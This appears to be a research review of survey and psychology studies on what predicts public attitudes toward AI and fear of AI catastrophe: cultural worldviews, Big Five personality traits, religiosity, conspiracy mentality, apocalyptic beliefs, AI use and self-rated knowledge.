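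Egalitarians were the least averse to AI. In a regression on 607 people that controlled for gender, age, race, party, education, and knowledge and experience of AI, individualists scored 0.134 points higher than egalitarians on an index of aversion to AI, and fatalists scored 0.168 points higher. Hierarchists scored 0.131 points higher, though that gap falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Egalitarians were therefore not especially hostile to AI in either of two studies that measured worldview differently. The studies aren't wholly independent, because both recruited participants through the company Lucid.

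The gaps in Livingston's data are also small, at about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation. Whether someone is an egalitarian explains only about 1% of the variance in aversion. The gaps were no longer statistically significant once he also controlled for how subjective people thought the decisions given to AI were. He takes this to mean that the effect vanished, but he asked only half the sample that question, which made the estimates less precise. The gap for individualists shrank only from 0.134 to 0.096.

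Livingston also tested the white male effect by comparing white men with white women, Black men and Black women. White men were less averse to AI than white women, but 0.24 points more averse than Black men, the least averse group. The sample included few Black men, since only 13% of respondents were Black and women outnumbered men. The result is still evidence against the idea that white men are uniquely relaxed about AI because they have a privileged position to defend.

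### The computing students

The 425 students whom O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call experts are more accurately described as technical professionals with some training in AI. They had just finished a graduate course in AI in Georgia Tech's online master's programs, and nearly all had worked in computing or another technical field, but only about 12% worked directly on AI.

They liked AI much more than the public did. On five-point scales, they scored 1.04 points higher on expecting a personal benefit, 0.82 points higher on expecting a benefit to society and 1.17 points higher on support for using AI. They supported government regulation in general about as much as the public did, and showed more support for regulating AI in weapons and predictive policing.

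One identity-based explanation is that people who earn a living from a technology persuade themselves that it is good for the world. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues consider the evidence for this mixed. Students rated profitable uses such as automating labor and self-driving cars as better for society than the public did, but they rated recommendation systems, which also earn the industry a great deal, slightly worse (by 0.16 points). The researchers therefore suspect that the students' views stem more from who they are and what they value than from their profession.

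That reading is plausible but uncertain. The students were more egalitarian and less skeptical of technology than the public, and both traits go with support for AI. They were also less individualistic and less averse to risk, which should have reduced their support. Among the values, then, much of the difference in support would have to come from techno-skepticism, which training in computer science could easily lower. Knowledge could also explain the result on recommendation systems, since people who have studied these systems know more about how they invade privacy and spread misinformation. Few of the students' salaries can have depended on recommendation systems in particular.

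Support for regulation is better evidence against simple self-interest as an explanation. People protecting their industry should oppose regulation more than outsiders do, but these students didn't. But they had less at stake than the founder of an AI company, and many were early in their careers.

### How far this reaches toward catastrophe

The techno-skepticism scale is a weak explanation because it predicts less favorable views of AI partly by asking about technology, which includes AI. One of its statements is "I am worried about where all this technology is leading," and another calls technology "dangerous and unmanageable." The causal direction is also doubtful. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume that values shape views of AI and not the reverse, since people seldom thought about AI in 2021. That was reasonable then, but today someone alarmed by AI would probably agree that technology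 has become dangerous.

The researchers removed the paths from all four values at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much techno-skepticism contributes by itself. Earlier research suggests that it contributes most. Lord cites an analysis that combined 17 studies of environmental risk, in which the average correlation with risk perception was 0.20 for egalitarianism, −0.13 for individualism and −0.08 for hierarchy. Even if these three values don't overlap at all, they explain about 6% of the variance (the sum of the squared correlations). In the AI study, the four values added 12 to 15 percentage points to the variance explained for every answer except support for use. Some of the difference must come from better measurement, but much of it is probably because people who distrust technology in general also distrust AI.

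None of the survey's outcomes measured views on AI catastrophe. Participants read a definition of AI that mentioned spam filters, skin-cancer diagnosis and predicting what people will buy online. Other uses in the survey included weapons, which can kill people but don't amount to a loss of human control over AI. The survey ended 18 months before ChatGPT was released.

The closest evidence on whether cultural worldviews predict concern about AI catastrophe is indirect. In Clearer Thinking's study, neither fiscal nor social conservatism was noticeably correlated with concern about superintelligence or about ceding control to AI. Fiscal conservatism is a rough substitute for Kahan's individualism scale, and social conservatism for his hierarchy scale, but a divide as wide as the one over climate change would still have been obvious.

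Rafe and colleagues argue that their analysis of Pew's 2024 data supports cultural theory. People who were more concerned about AI also considered road hazards, such as speeding and drunk driving, more serious. The researchers take this as a sign that underlying worldviews shape how people perceive many risks.

Their analysis includes party and ideology but no worldview scale, so it can't show that worldviews are responsible. The pattern also doesn't match the distinctive prediction of cultural theory, that each way of life leads people to worry about some dangers and play down others. An egalitarian, for example, should worry about chemical plants but not much about disrespect for authority. People who worry more about everything, from chatbots to drunk drivers, may be more anxious or may tend to choose strong answers on surveys.

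### Testing the knowledge prediction on AI

If identity-protective cognition shapes views on AI, egalitarians and individualists who know little about AI should give similar answers, and those who know a lot should give very different ones. Testing this requires giving the same people worldview scales, a knowledge quiz and a question about AI catastrophe, then allowing the effect of knowledge to differ by worldview in the analysis.

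The Cultural Cognition Project (2011), Kahan's research group, routinely asks people how much risk something poses to "human health, safety, or prosperity," from 0 for none to 10 for extreme. Asking the same question about "AI escaping human control" would let researchers compare its perceived risk with that of climate change and nuclear power on the same scale.

Neither of the two AI studies ran this test. The structural equation model had no interaction terms. Livingston's regression included knowledge of AI, but only as a control, which assumes that knowing more has the same effect on people of every worldview.

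The closest thing to a test of Kahan's theory is the comparison between the students and the public. In an exploratory analysis, the values affected support for AI in similar directions in both samples for most uses. Weapons were an exception, with egalitarians more supportive among the public but less supportive among the students. The researchers think that campaigns against such weapons may have persuaded people in computing without reaching the public. This is roughly what Kahan's theory predicts for informed egalitarians, as they learn which position their side takes. But informed egalitarians may also just have better reasons for their view, and the students differed from the public in sex, age, income and nationality as well as in knowledge.

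The theory also applies only if people care what their friends think about AI. *AI Topline 1* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026) describes AI as "not a polarized issue" among American adults, based on a survey that found trends similar to those in a 2022 survey. Polls from September 2026 show wider gaps between the parties, so that description may already be out of date. If views on AI have only recently become a sign of group membership, Kahan's theory would predict no strong worldview effect in older data, and a survey repeated now could show one.

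### Do worldviews cause perceptions of risk?

Kahan's experiments randomly assign the information people receive, but not their worldviews. They can therefore show that egalitarians and individualists respond differently to the same text, but not that worldview causes the difference, because the two groups also differ in their prior beliefs and in whom they trust. There is a separate dispute over whether such responses are motivated reasoning.

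To show that worldviews cause perceptions of risk, researchers would have to change people's worldviews and measure the effect. Lord tried this in Britain with 594 people. He reminded some of them of their own death and prompted them to think about equality. Psychologists think reminders of death make people cling to whatever values are on their minds, so he expected these participants to become more egalitarian and therefore to see environmental and social risks differently. Their worldviews didn't shift, and neither did their ratings of risk. Because worldviews didn't change, the experiment couldn't test whether they affect perceptions of risk. It may only show that a few minutes in a survey can't change a person's idea of a good society, which is expected of a lasting trait.

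Lord also had to build new scales for Britain, because the existing ones were developed in the United States and work less well elsewhere. An item about American arguments over race or welfare may mean something different to British respondents. He tested his own items in interviews and then in a survey of 1,533 people, and ended up with nine for hierarchy and six for individualism. The scales broadly predicted which risks people worried about, even after he controlled for left-right politics.

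The original four scales have done poorly in Europe. A British version explained about 5% of the variance in risk perceptions, little more than the 3.4% in one American study. In a large French survey, individualism was associated with only one of 13 hazards, city crime. According to its glossary, the Cultural Cognition Project had recorded uses of Kahan's scales in England, Switzerland, Australia, Norway and Slovakia by 2018, a narrow range of mostly rich European countries.

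### National culture

*Individualism-Collectivism and Risk Perception Around the World* compares countries rather than individuals, using a poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries. People in more individualistic countries saw less risk in daily life, even after the analysis controlled for their own experience of harm. If the same held for AI, Americans and Western Europeans should be among the least worried people in the world.

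Howell (2025), in *WEIRD?*, reports that people in developed Western economies had significantly less positive general attitudes toward AI than people elsewhere in a 2023 survey of 31 countries. She offers several possible reasons. People outside the West may think of machines differently, or may see an algorithm as an improvement where officials are corrupt or inconsistent. Westerners may instead have an unusual psychology, the idea behind the acronym WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic).

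In surveys of 47 countries from 2024 and 2025, people in more democratic countries accepted and trusted AI less, and regarded it as less trustworthy, which fits the idea that institutions affect attitudes to AI. The association weakens but doesn't disappear after adjusting for population characteristics and knowledge of AI. It also holds when democracy is measured before the AI boom, so the boom can't have produced it by changing governments. But democracy, wealth and individualism tend to go together, and their effects are hard to separate with only 47 countries. Citizens of authoritarian states may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes.

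A pattern among individuals can reverse among countries. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion about ChatGPT, predicts that individualism will go with favorable views, based on the American result of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. But that result doesn't guarantee that AI will be more popular in individualistic countries. Suppose 60% of individualists and 50% of communitarians like AI in one country, while 80% and 70% do in another. If individualists are 80% of the first population and 20% of the second, then 58% of people like AI in the first country and 72% in the second, so AI is less popular in the more individualistic country. Something other than individualism, such as the state of the economy, would explain the difference between the countries.

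A study of more than 10,000 people in 20 countries asked about AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and journalists. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* reports that fears varied substantially by country and by occupation. Dong and Conway explain in *American Psychologist* that people fear AI in a job when they think the job requires psychological traits that AI can't have. For example, someone who thinks judges need compassion and machines can't have it will fear an AI judge. The study attributes differences between countries to what people expect of someone in each job and what they think AI could become, rather than to some countries being more fearful in general.

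Beliefs about what machines can be also divide people who worry about an AI catastrophe from those who don't, but here they may work in the opposite direction. Andreessen dismisses the danger because he thinks AI has no goals and can't come alive, while people who are concerned think advanced AI could pursue goals of its own. Someone who believes machines can't have humanlike traits might therefore fear an AI judge but dismiss the risk of an AI takeover.

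## Personality, religion and conspiracy belief

When people find someone's view of AI risk strange, they often attribute it to temperament. They see worried people as anxious or prone to believe in an apocalypse, and dismissive people as complacent or in love with technology. Psychologists can measure most of these traits, and several teams have compared them with views on AI. Nearly all of these teams asked whether people like AI or fear it in daily life. Only a few small studies came close to asking about AI catastrophe.

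### Five traits and several scales

Most personality research uses five broad traits, called the Big Five. Openness is curiosity and a taste for new things, conscientiousness is diligence and self-discipline, and extraversion is sociability. Agreeableness is warmth and readiness to trust others, and neuroticism is a tendency to feel anxious and cope badly with stress. People rate how well short statements describe them, for example that they are talkative or can be tense. These traits change slowly in adults, so opinions about AI are unlikely to have caused them. That is an advantage over techno-skepticism, which partly measures opinions about AI.

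Scales for views on AI vary more. *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a twelve-item scale, ATTARI-12. Its items, reproduced in TU Chemnitz's *ATTARI*, include "I am afraid of AI" and "AI creates problems rather than solving them." Half are worded in favor of AI and half against it, so people who agree with everything score in the middle. This balance was worthwhile because, among 490 Americans who tried the scale, the direction of the wording accounted for about a fifth of the systematic variance in the answers.

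ATTARI-12 is a consistent measure of general attitudes toward AI. When 150 German students filled it in twice, about a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.80. A predictor could therefore explain up to 80% of the variance in ATTARI-12 scores, by the same reasoning that gave a ceiling of 64% for Annenberg's question. If personality explains little of that variance, careless answers aren't the reason.

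The five-item ATAI scale comes closer to measuring concern about catastrophe. Two items measure acceptance of AI and three measure fear. One fear item is about AI destroying humankind, but another is about AI taking jobs, so two people can get the same score for very different reasons.

### Who likes AI

Stein and colleagues gave ATTARI-12 and a set of personality questionnaires to 298 American adults, two-thirds of them men, recruited through a paid-task website. They added predictors to a regression in steps. Age and sex explained 2% of the variance in ATTARI-12 scores, and the Big Five added 8 percentage points. The "Dark Triad" of manipulativeness, psychopathy and narcissism added less than 1 point. Conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to believe in hidden plots, added 4 points, for a total of 14%. Eleven unrelated predictors would explain almost 4% by chance in a sample this size,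 so the corrected figure is about 11%.

Agreeableness was the only Big Five trait that clearly predicted liking AI. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on liking AI. Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people are more inclined to trust the companies behind a technology they can't judge for themselves. More neurotic people also liked AI slightly more (a coefficient of 0.10), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but this could be due to chance.

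*Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well‑Being and the Role of Personal Factors* (Liebherr, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger role for neuroticism. The study surveyed 281 adults in the United Kingdom and 281 in the Arab states of the Gulf in late 2023. In both samples, people higher in neuroticism thought AI contributed less to their well-being. Neuroticism, the other Big Five traits, age, sex, self-rated skill with AI and beliefs about control over one's life together explained 31% of the variance in AI's perceived contribution to well-being in the UK sample and 47% in the Gulf sample.

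Those figures probably overstate how much personality shapes opinions of AI. The researchers took a standard well-being questionnaire, which covers things like positive emotion, meaning and accomplishment, and changed only the introduction, so that people answered while thinking of AI and its presence in society. Neurotic people tend to score low on well-being questionnaires whatever the introduction, so some of the link may come from how they feel in general. Self-rated skill with AI also predicted the answers, with coefficients of 0.22 in Britain and 0.24 in the Gulf, which are close to the figures for neuroticism and larger than those for most of the other Big Five traits. Dolan (2026), in *How personality and culture relate to our perceptions of artificial intelligence*, quotes two of the researchers saying they had expected personality to dominate.

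Liebherr and colleagues summarize an earlier study that used the ATAI scale with 367 German adults and 879 Chinese adults, most of them students. Neuroticism correlated at 0.14 with fear of AI in both countries. This was the only link between a Big Five trait and views on AI that appeared in both. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the trait.

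| Study | Sample | Outcome | Neuroticism | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | 298 Americans | Liking AI | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.27 |
| Liebherr and colleagues | 281 Britons | AI good for well-being | −0.27 | 0.23 |
| Liebherr and colleagues | 281 Gulf Arabs | AI good for well-being | −0.23 | 0.04 (could be chance) |
| German–Chinese study | 367 Germans | Fear of AI | 0.14 | Not in the regression |
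| German–Chinese study | 879 Chinese | Fear of AI | 0.08 (could be chance) | −0.11 |

Agreeable people were more favorable toward AI or less fearful of it in three of the four samples with a reported coefficient, and the fourth coefficient was close to zero. Neurotic people were less favorable or more fearful in every sample except the American one.

A correlation of 0.14 between neuroticism and fear of AI is very small. If researchers split people at the median on both measures, about 54% of the more neurotic half would fall in the more fearful half, compared with 46% of the less neurotic half.

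Results from other countries are mixed, and summaries of them can mislead. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a Turkish study as showing that agreeable people have worse attitudes toward AI. Liebherr and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that agreeable people tolerate AI's drawbacks better. These accounts probably conflict because the negative half of the scale is reverse-scored, so a high score means fewer negative views.

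Studies of Chinese medical students are about AI in medicine. In *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* (2026), open and agreeable students were more receptive to AI, while conscientious and neurotic students were more reserved. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* (2026) reports that neurotic students worried slightly more about data privacy, and that agreeable students worried slightly less that care would become less humane. Worry about data privacy has little to do with whether AI will escape human control.

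### From disliking AI to expecting a catastrophe

Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 Germans to rate possible developments in AI over the next decade, drawn from a list of 71 that included AI seeing humans as a threat. How good or bad a development seemed depended almost entirely on its perceived risks and benefits, and had no significant relation to how likely people thought it was. The comparison was between developments rather than people, but it is a reason to doubt that a trait associated with disliking AI is also associated with expecting the worst from it.

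Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, measured general attitudes toward AI and fear of the singularity in 159 American adults. The singularity is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and starts improving itself. One of the seven items in the fear scale was a concern that AI would become smarter than people and "uncontrollable," which is close to one half of the definition of AI catastrophe. Fear of the singularity correlated at −0.30 with a favorable general attitude, so the two share only about 9% of their variance, and many people who like AI are afraid of where it could lead.

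In June 2023, the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans and measured the Big Five, which Coelho and colleagues did not. The survey included statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world." Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants disagreed with such statements. Neurotic and lonely people viewed AI's large-scale impact less favorably, while agreeable people and those with more social confidence and self-esteem viewed it more favorably. Hedrih gives the directions of these links but not their sizes. The results also cover a broad mix of hopes and fears, not just fear of an AI takeover. About half of the participants had just spent at least ten minutes with a chatbot, which may have affected their answers.

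In the most direct test so far, *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) asked 472 adults in Serbia, with an average age of 25, a new set of questions about whether ChatGPT is a danger to humanity. Among women, introverts were more likely to see a danger (coefficient of −0.17 for extraversion), and so were those who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism (0.13), a preference for order, tradition and obedience. Emotionality, the trait in the questionnaire that most resembles neuroticism, had no significant effect in either sex.

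Neither extraversion nor authoritarianism had a significant effect among men. But the sample included only about 130 men, and the researchers didn't test whether the effects differed by sex. The personality questionnaire was also short and had low reliability, which would hide modest effects. The best predictor by far was a negative view of AI in general, with a coefficient of about 0.5 in both sexes, which alone would account for roughly a quarter of the variance.

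The claim that people concerned about AI are simply anxious has little support. Neuroticism is weakly associated with fear of AI in daily life. It is also associated with a less favorable view of AI's effects on the world, though the size of that association was not reported, and it had no detectable link with seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity. No study seems to have compared Big Five scores with people's estimates of the probability of extinction.

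### Conspiracy belief

In the survey by Stein and colleagues, people who scored one standard deviation higher on conspiracy mentality scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on liking AI. None of the five conspiracy mentality items names a particular plot. One, for example, is that the public never hears about many major events. A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the result, because ATTARI-12, the scale for attitudes toward AI, has equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable items.

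Stein and colleagues attribute the link between conspiracy belief and negative views of AI to distrust. People who suspect governments and large organizations of hiding things will probably suspect the organizations that build AI. The researchers also mention conspiracy theories such as the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contain tiny surveillance chips. They add that objections to AI may be justified, and people can think a technology company hides its mistakes without believing in secret plots.

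The study measured whether people like AI, not whether they expect a catastrophe, so it doesn't show that people concerned about AI risk are prone to conspiracy theories. Conspiracy mentality could just as easily make people dismiss the risk. The claims that warnings about extinction are a sales pitch or the work of rich donors might be true, but they would appeal to anyone who suspects that powerful people are hiding their real aims. If conspiracy mentality leads some people to distrust AI companies and others to distrust the warnings, its overall correlation with belief in AI catastrophe could be near zero even though it strongly affects both groups.

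### Religion and spirituality

Religion could also either raise or lower concern about AI. A believer might expect an apocalypse and see AI as a likely instrument of it, or might trust that God would not let a machine end the human race. Expecting an apocalypse also does not necessarily mean fearing it. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, more people thought an act of God was likely to wipe out humanity than were concerned about that happening.

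In the survey by Coelho and colleagues, religiosity correlated at 0.15 with fear of the singularity, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance. With 159 people, the true correlation could be anything from about zero to 0.3. More religious people expected worse consequences from the singularity (0.21), but the survey measured these with items about social harms, such as an increase in loneliness, rather than catastrophes. Religiosity had no significant link with general AI attitude (0.07).

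The sample was unusual, since 45% of participants said they were not at all religious and 56% leaned left politically. Still, its figures are consistent with those from Clearer Thinking's survey, in which concern about superintelligence correlated noticeably with spirituality but not with religiosity. Spirituality would explain about 4% of the variation in that concern, and religiosity about 2% or less.

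It is unclear why spirituality should matter more than religiosity. Spiritual people may be more willing to believe that a machine could have a mind or will of its own, which would make a takeover easier to imagine. They may also value something in human life that they think machines threaten. A survey could separate these possibilities by asking whether AI can have goals. Liebherr and colleagues cite research linking spirituality with attitudes toward AI across cultures, but this research also concerns attitudes rather than beliefs about catastrophe.

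### Belief in the end of the world

Andreessen's charge that people worried about AI are a millenarian cult implies that their fear comes from a broader expectation that the world will end. The psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues have measured such expectations in more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans in their sample believed the world would end within their lifetime.

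Earlier researchers had mostly asked only whether people thought the end was near, according to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*. Billet's team suspected that the details of the belief affect whether people who expect the end give up on the future. They distinguished beliefs about how close the end is, whether humans will cause it, whether a god will, how much control a person has over it, and whether to fear or welcome it.

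Particle.news' *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America* reports that Americans who believed the world would end soon and that humans would cause it saw greater risk from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological threats. They were also more supportive of sweeping action against those threats, so their belief that humanity is in danger went with a desire to prevent disaster rather than fatalism.

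This is the best evidence that people who expect the world to end are also more concerned about technology, but it is weak evidence that this expectation causes concern about AI. The pattern held for all five kinds of threat, so it may reflect a tendency to see danger everywhere, like the link between worry about AI and worry about drunk drivers in Pew's data. Causation could also run the other way. Someone persuaded by arguments that AI will probably kill everyone within thirty years has to say that the world will end soon and that humans will be the cause. Researchers could avoid this problem by asking only about ways the world could end that don't involve AI, such as those in religious prophecy, and checking whether belief in them predicts concern about AI.

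If a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime, they could make up at most 45% of the 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Most of the concerned must then have some other reason. But people who expect the world to end soon could make up most of the 38% who were very concerned.

People concerned about AI risk also don't closely resemble the believers Andreessen describes, who look forward to a purified order after the upheaval. People who campaign against extinction from AI fear it and think humans can prevent it. Hope for a better world after an upheaval is at least as common a theme among AI enthusiasts. Billet told the broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others. An enthusiast who expects great abundance after a rough transition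 might stay calm for the same reason, though nobody has tested this.

Few members of the public seem to share that hopeful view of the singularity. In the survey by Coelho and colleagues, participants averaged 2.6 out of 5 on a scale of positive feelings about it, below the midpoint, and 3.4 on the fear scale. Religious participants were no more likely than others to welcome it.

### The same traits in the dismissive

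If neuroticism correlates at 0.14 with fear of AI, emotional stability correlates equally with not fearing it, so the correlation doesn't show whether anxious people exaggerate the danger or calm people overlook it.

The choice of scales has favored the less flattering description of people who worry about AI. Stein and colleagues point out that several older questionnaires, including the AI Anxiety Scale, cover only negative views of AI. A researcher using that scale can identify people who are anxious about AI but not people who are overconfident about it.

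A recent exception is "AI pessimism aversion," which *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* defines as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. In a sample of 543 people from several countries, the concept overlapped strongly with single questions about positive and negative attitudes toward AI, so it may add little to a general measure of liking AI. The definition also assumes that optimists are mistaken, much as the term "AI anxiety" suggests that worried people are mistaken.

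Enthusiasm for technology is easier to measure without prejudging the answer. *Conditional Values* (2026), a comparison across countries, reports that belief in the benefits of science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favorable view of AI, though its strength varied by country. Dropping that question lowered the statistical model's accuracy by only about 0.02, on a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction, so other answers must have contained much of the same information. The outcome is again whether people favor AI, not whether they think it is dangerous. Someone who believes in the power of technology may be more inclined than others to think that AI could become powerful enough to take over.

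Internal locus of control, the belief that one's own actions decide how life goes, might also encourage complacency about AI. In the study by Liebherr and colleagues, people who scored higher on it thought AI did more for their well-being (coefficients of 0.11 in Britain and 0.28 in the Gulf). People who feel in control of their own lives may also assume that humanity will stay in control of AI, but the survey had no question about that.

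| Trait | Charge against the concerned | Charge against the dismissive | Nearest outcome studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | High: they see disaster everywhere | Low: they overlook danger | ChatGPT as a danger to humanity |
| Agreeableness | Low: they are suspicious | High: they trust AI companies too easily | AI's large-scale impact |
| Conspiracy mentality | They suspect a plot behind AI | They suspect a plot behind the warnings | Liking AI |
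| Religiosity | They expect an apocalypse | They trust God to prevent one | Fear of uncontrollable AI |
| End-of-the-world belief | They think the end is near | They think it is in God's hands, or welcome it | Technological threats in general |
| Faith in technology | They overrate its power | They overrate its benefits | Favoring AI |
| Internal locus of control | Low: they feel helpless | High: they overrate human control | Effect of AI on well-being |

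Even a study that compared all of these traits with belief in AI catastrophe couldn't show whether anxious or calm people were misjudging the risk, because its true size is unknown. Researchers would need to test both groups on dangers with known odds, such as plane crashes or house fires. It would count against anxious people's judgment if they overestimated these dangers while calm people got them right, and against calm people's judgment if they underestimated them.

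## Knowledge of AI, use of AI and trust in institutions

If people form their views of AI mainly from information and experience, those who know it well or use it often should answer differently from those who don't. Their answers do differ, but two large differences are in opposite directions.

In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In the summer of 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected its impact on the United States to be negative, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), based on a survey of 1,090 adults in November 2025, shows an even wider gap in the same direction as Annenberg's on a similar question.

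| Poll | Answer | Never use AI | Use it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 37% | 63% |
| NORC, November 2025 | AI will make American society worse | 65% | 31% |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 54% | 29% |

### How both results can hold

The polls asked about different outcomes, and a person who finds AI useful may also find it powerful enough to be frightening. In Annenberg's results, the gap between heavy users and non-users depended on the subject. 31% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for education, against 49% of non-users, but the two groups were nearly identical on jobs (57% and 58%) and privacy (69% and 68%). Heavy users may be more hopeful about education because AI has already helped them there. It isn't clear whether views on extinction should follow the pattern for education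 or the one for jobs and privacy.

Age also affected the two results differently. In 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older, and young people were presumably more likely to use AI. Suppose that 40% of frequent users were under 30 and 10% were 65 or older, while 15% of people who never used AI were under 30 and 30% were 65 or older. If 47% of those aged 30 to 64 were concerned, age alone would make about 51% of frequent users and 44% of never-users concerned. That gap is about 7 points, while YouGov found a gap of 26. For age to explain the whole gap, nearly all the frequent users would have to be young and nearly all the never-users old.

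In Annenberg's survey, adults under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to be heavy users (37% against 21%) and to expect a negative impact (47% against 30%). So comparing people of the same age would probably widen the difference between users and non-users.

Interest in AI may explain more of the 2023 result. ChatGPT was less than five months old, so people who already used such tools often were probably following the news about them, including the recent open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Frequent users and people who never used AI were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity (70% and 69%), so frequent users were not simply more fearful or more inclined to answer "concerned." But people who never used AI were also less concerned about some other causes of extinction, so part of the gap may have little to do with AI.

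The kind of person who uses AI has changed since 2023, when frequent users were early adopters. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that by the summer of 2026, 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. By then a frequent user could be almost anyone, and non-users probably included more people who avoided AI because they disliked it.

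Attitudes may partly cause use, and Annenberg's two survey waves offer weak evidence of this. Between spring and summer, the share of adults who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The share with negative views rose among non-users (from 46% to 54%) but fell among light users (47% to 40%) and heavy users (34% to 29%), while overall opinion barely changed. This pattern would appear if disenchanted users gave up AI and so moved into the non-user group. However, the groups are small enough that chance could account for the changes.

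### The missing breakdown

Recent poll answers about extinction risk, broken down by AI use, would settle much of this, but no pollster seems to have published any from 2025 or 2026. Between March 31 and April 2, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens how often they used AI and how concerned they were about AI ending the human race. Its tables break down the answers by sex, age, race, education, party, income and region, but not by AI use.

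In that poll, 45% were concerned, about the same as in 2023, but the age gap had disappeared. Among adults under 30, 43% were concerned, compared with 44% of those 65 and older. Age differences would therefore no longer make users look more concerned than non-users.

Education can serve as a rough proxy for AI use, since NORC found that 78% of graduates used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally, compared with 50% of people with no more than a high-school education. In YouGov's poll, graduates were about as likely as others to say they were concerned, but much more likely to say they were not concerned.

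| AI ending the human race, spring 2026 | No degree | College degree |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned | 46% | 43% |
| Not very or not at all concerned | 32% | 48% |
| Not sure | 22% | 10% |

Among people who gave an opinion, 59% of non-graduates and 47% of graduates were concerned. Among all respondents, the two groups differed little in the share who were concerned but a lot in the share who were unconcerned. "Not sure" answers may also have affected the 2023 result. YouGov noted then that frequent AI users were much less likely than other Americans to be unsure about a pause in AI development, and more likely to oppose one. If people who never used AI were also more often unsure about extinction, that alone would have lowered the share of them who were concerned.

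If frequent AI users now answer as graduates do, the 2023 gap has closed or even reversed, but this is a guess because having a degree is a poor measure of AI use.

In December 2025, YouGov found that 77% of adults were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, while 30% had not used AI in the past year. Most of the concerned adults must therefore have used AI in that year. Even if every non-user was concerned, so were 47 of the other 70 adults in every 100, or about two-thirds. These totals don't show whether users were more or less concerned than non-users, and "a threat to humanity" is a looser phrase than extinction.

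### What people know and what they think they know

Surveys usually measure knowledge of AI by asking people how much they know. In the July 2026 Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults from an online volunteer sample, 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents then judged whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, and scored 48% on average.

Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics, and the group scored 49%. If daily users are 27% of adults, about 51% of other adults said they understood the basics, and that group scored just under 48%. Daily users were therefore about 31 percentage points more likely to say they understood the basics, but they scored only one or two points higher.

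The quiz may not be a good measure of knowledge either. Someone who guessed on every statement would average 50%, unless "don't know" counted as a wrong answer. A test on which most people do no better than guessing can't separate the informed from the uninformed very well, so daily users and other people could differ more in knowledge than their scores suggest.

Another weakness of self-rated knowledge is that it may rise with exposure alone. Annenberg asked how much people had heard, read or seen about AI, and 91% of heavy users said at least a moderate amount, compared with 53% of non-users. When the same people answered again four months later, their two answers correlated at only 0.56, versus 0.64 for their views on AI's impact. A survey that compares "knowledgeable" people with others on this basis is largely comparing users with non-users, or confident people with modest ones.

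Self-rated knowledge of AI only weakly predicts concern about catastrophe. In Clearer Thinking's study, its correlation with concern about superintelligence, or about ceding control to AI, was below 0.15. This may be because knowledge raises concern in some people and lowers it in others, as Kahan's theory predicts for people with different worldviews, so the effects cancel out in the average.

Knowing more about AI could plausibly raise or lower concern. Jovančević and colleagues suggest that people who know little about chatbots may see them as a "black box" and worry about what they will do, while people who know how they work find them more predictable. People who dismiss AI risk tend to argue similarly that those who worry don't understand software. But a person who learns more may also discover how poorly developers can explain what their own models do. Knowing basic facts about chatbots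 also doesn't settle whether people could control a much more capable system. Familiarity with specific safety concepts, which Field asked AI experts about, is more relevant to that question, but polls of the public rarely measure it.

Knowledge of AI has a clearer link with views on policy. In the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, people who knew more about AI were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, even with education, income and perceived risk held fixed.

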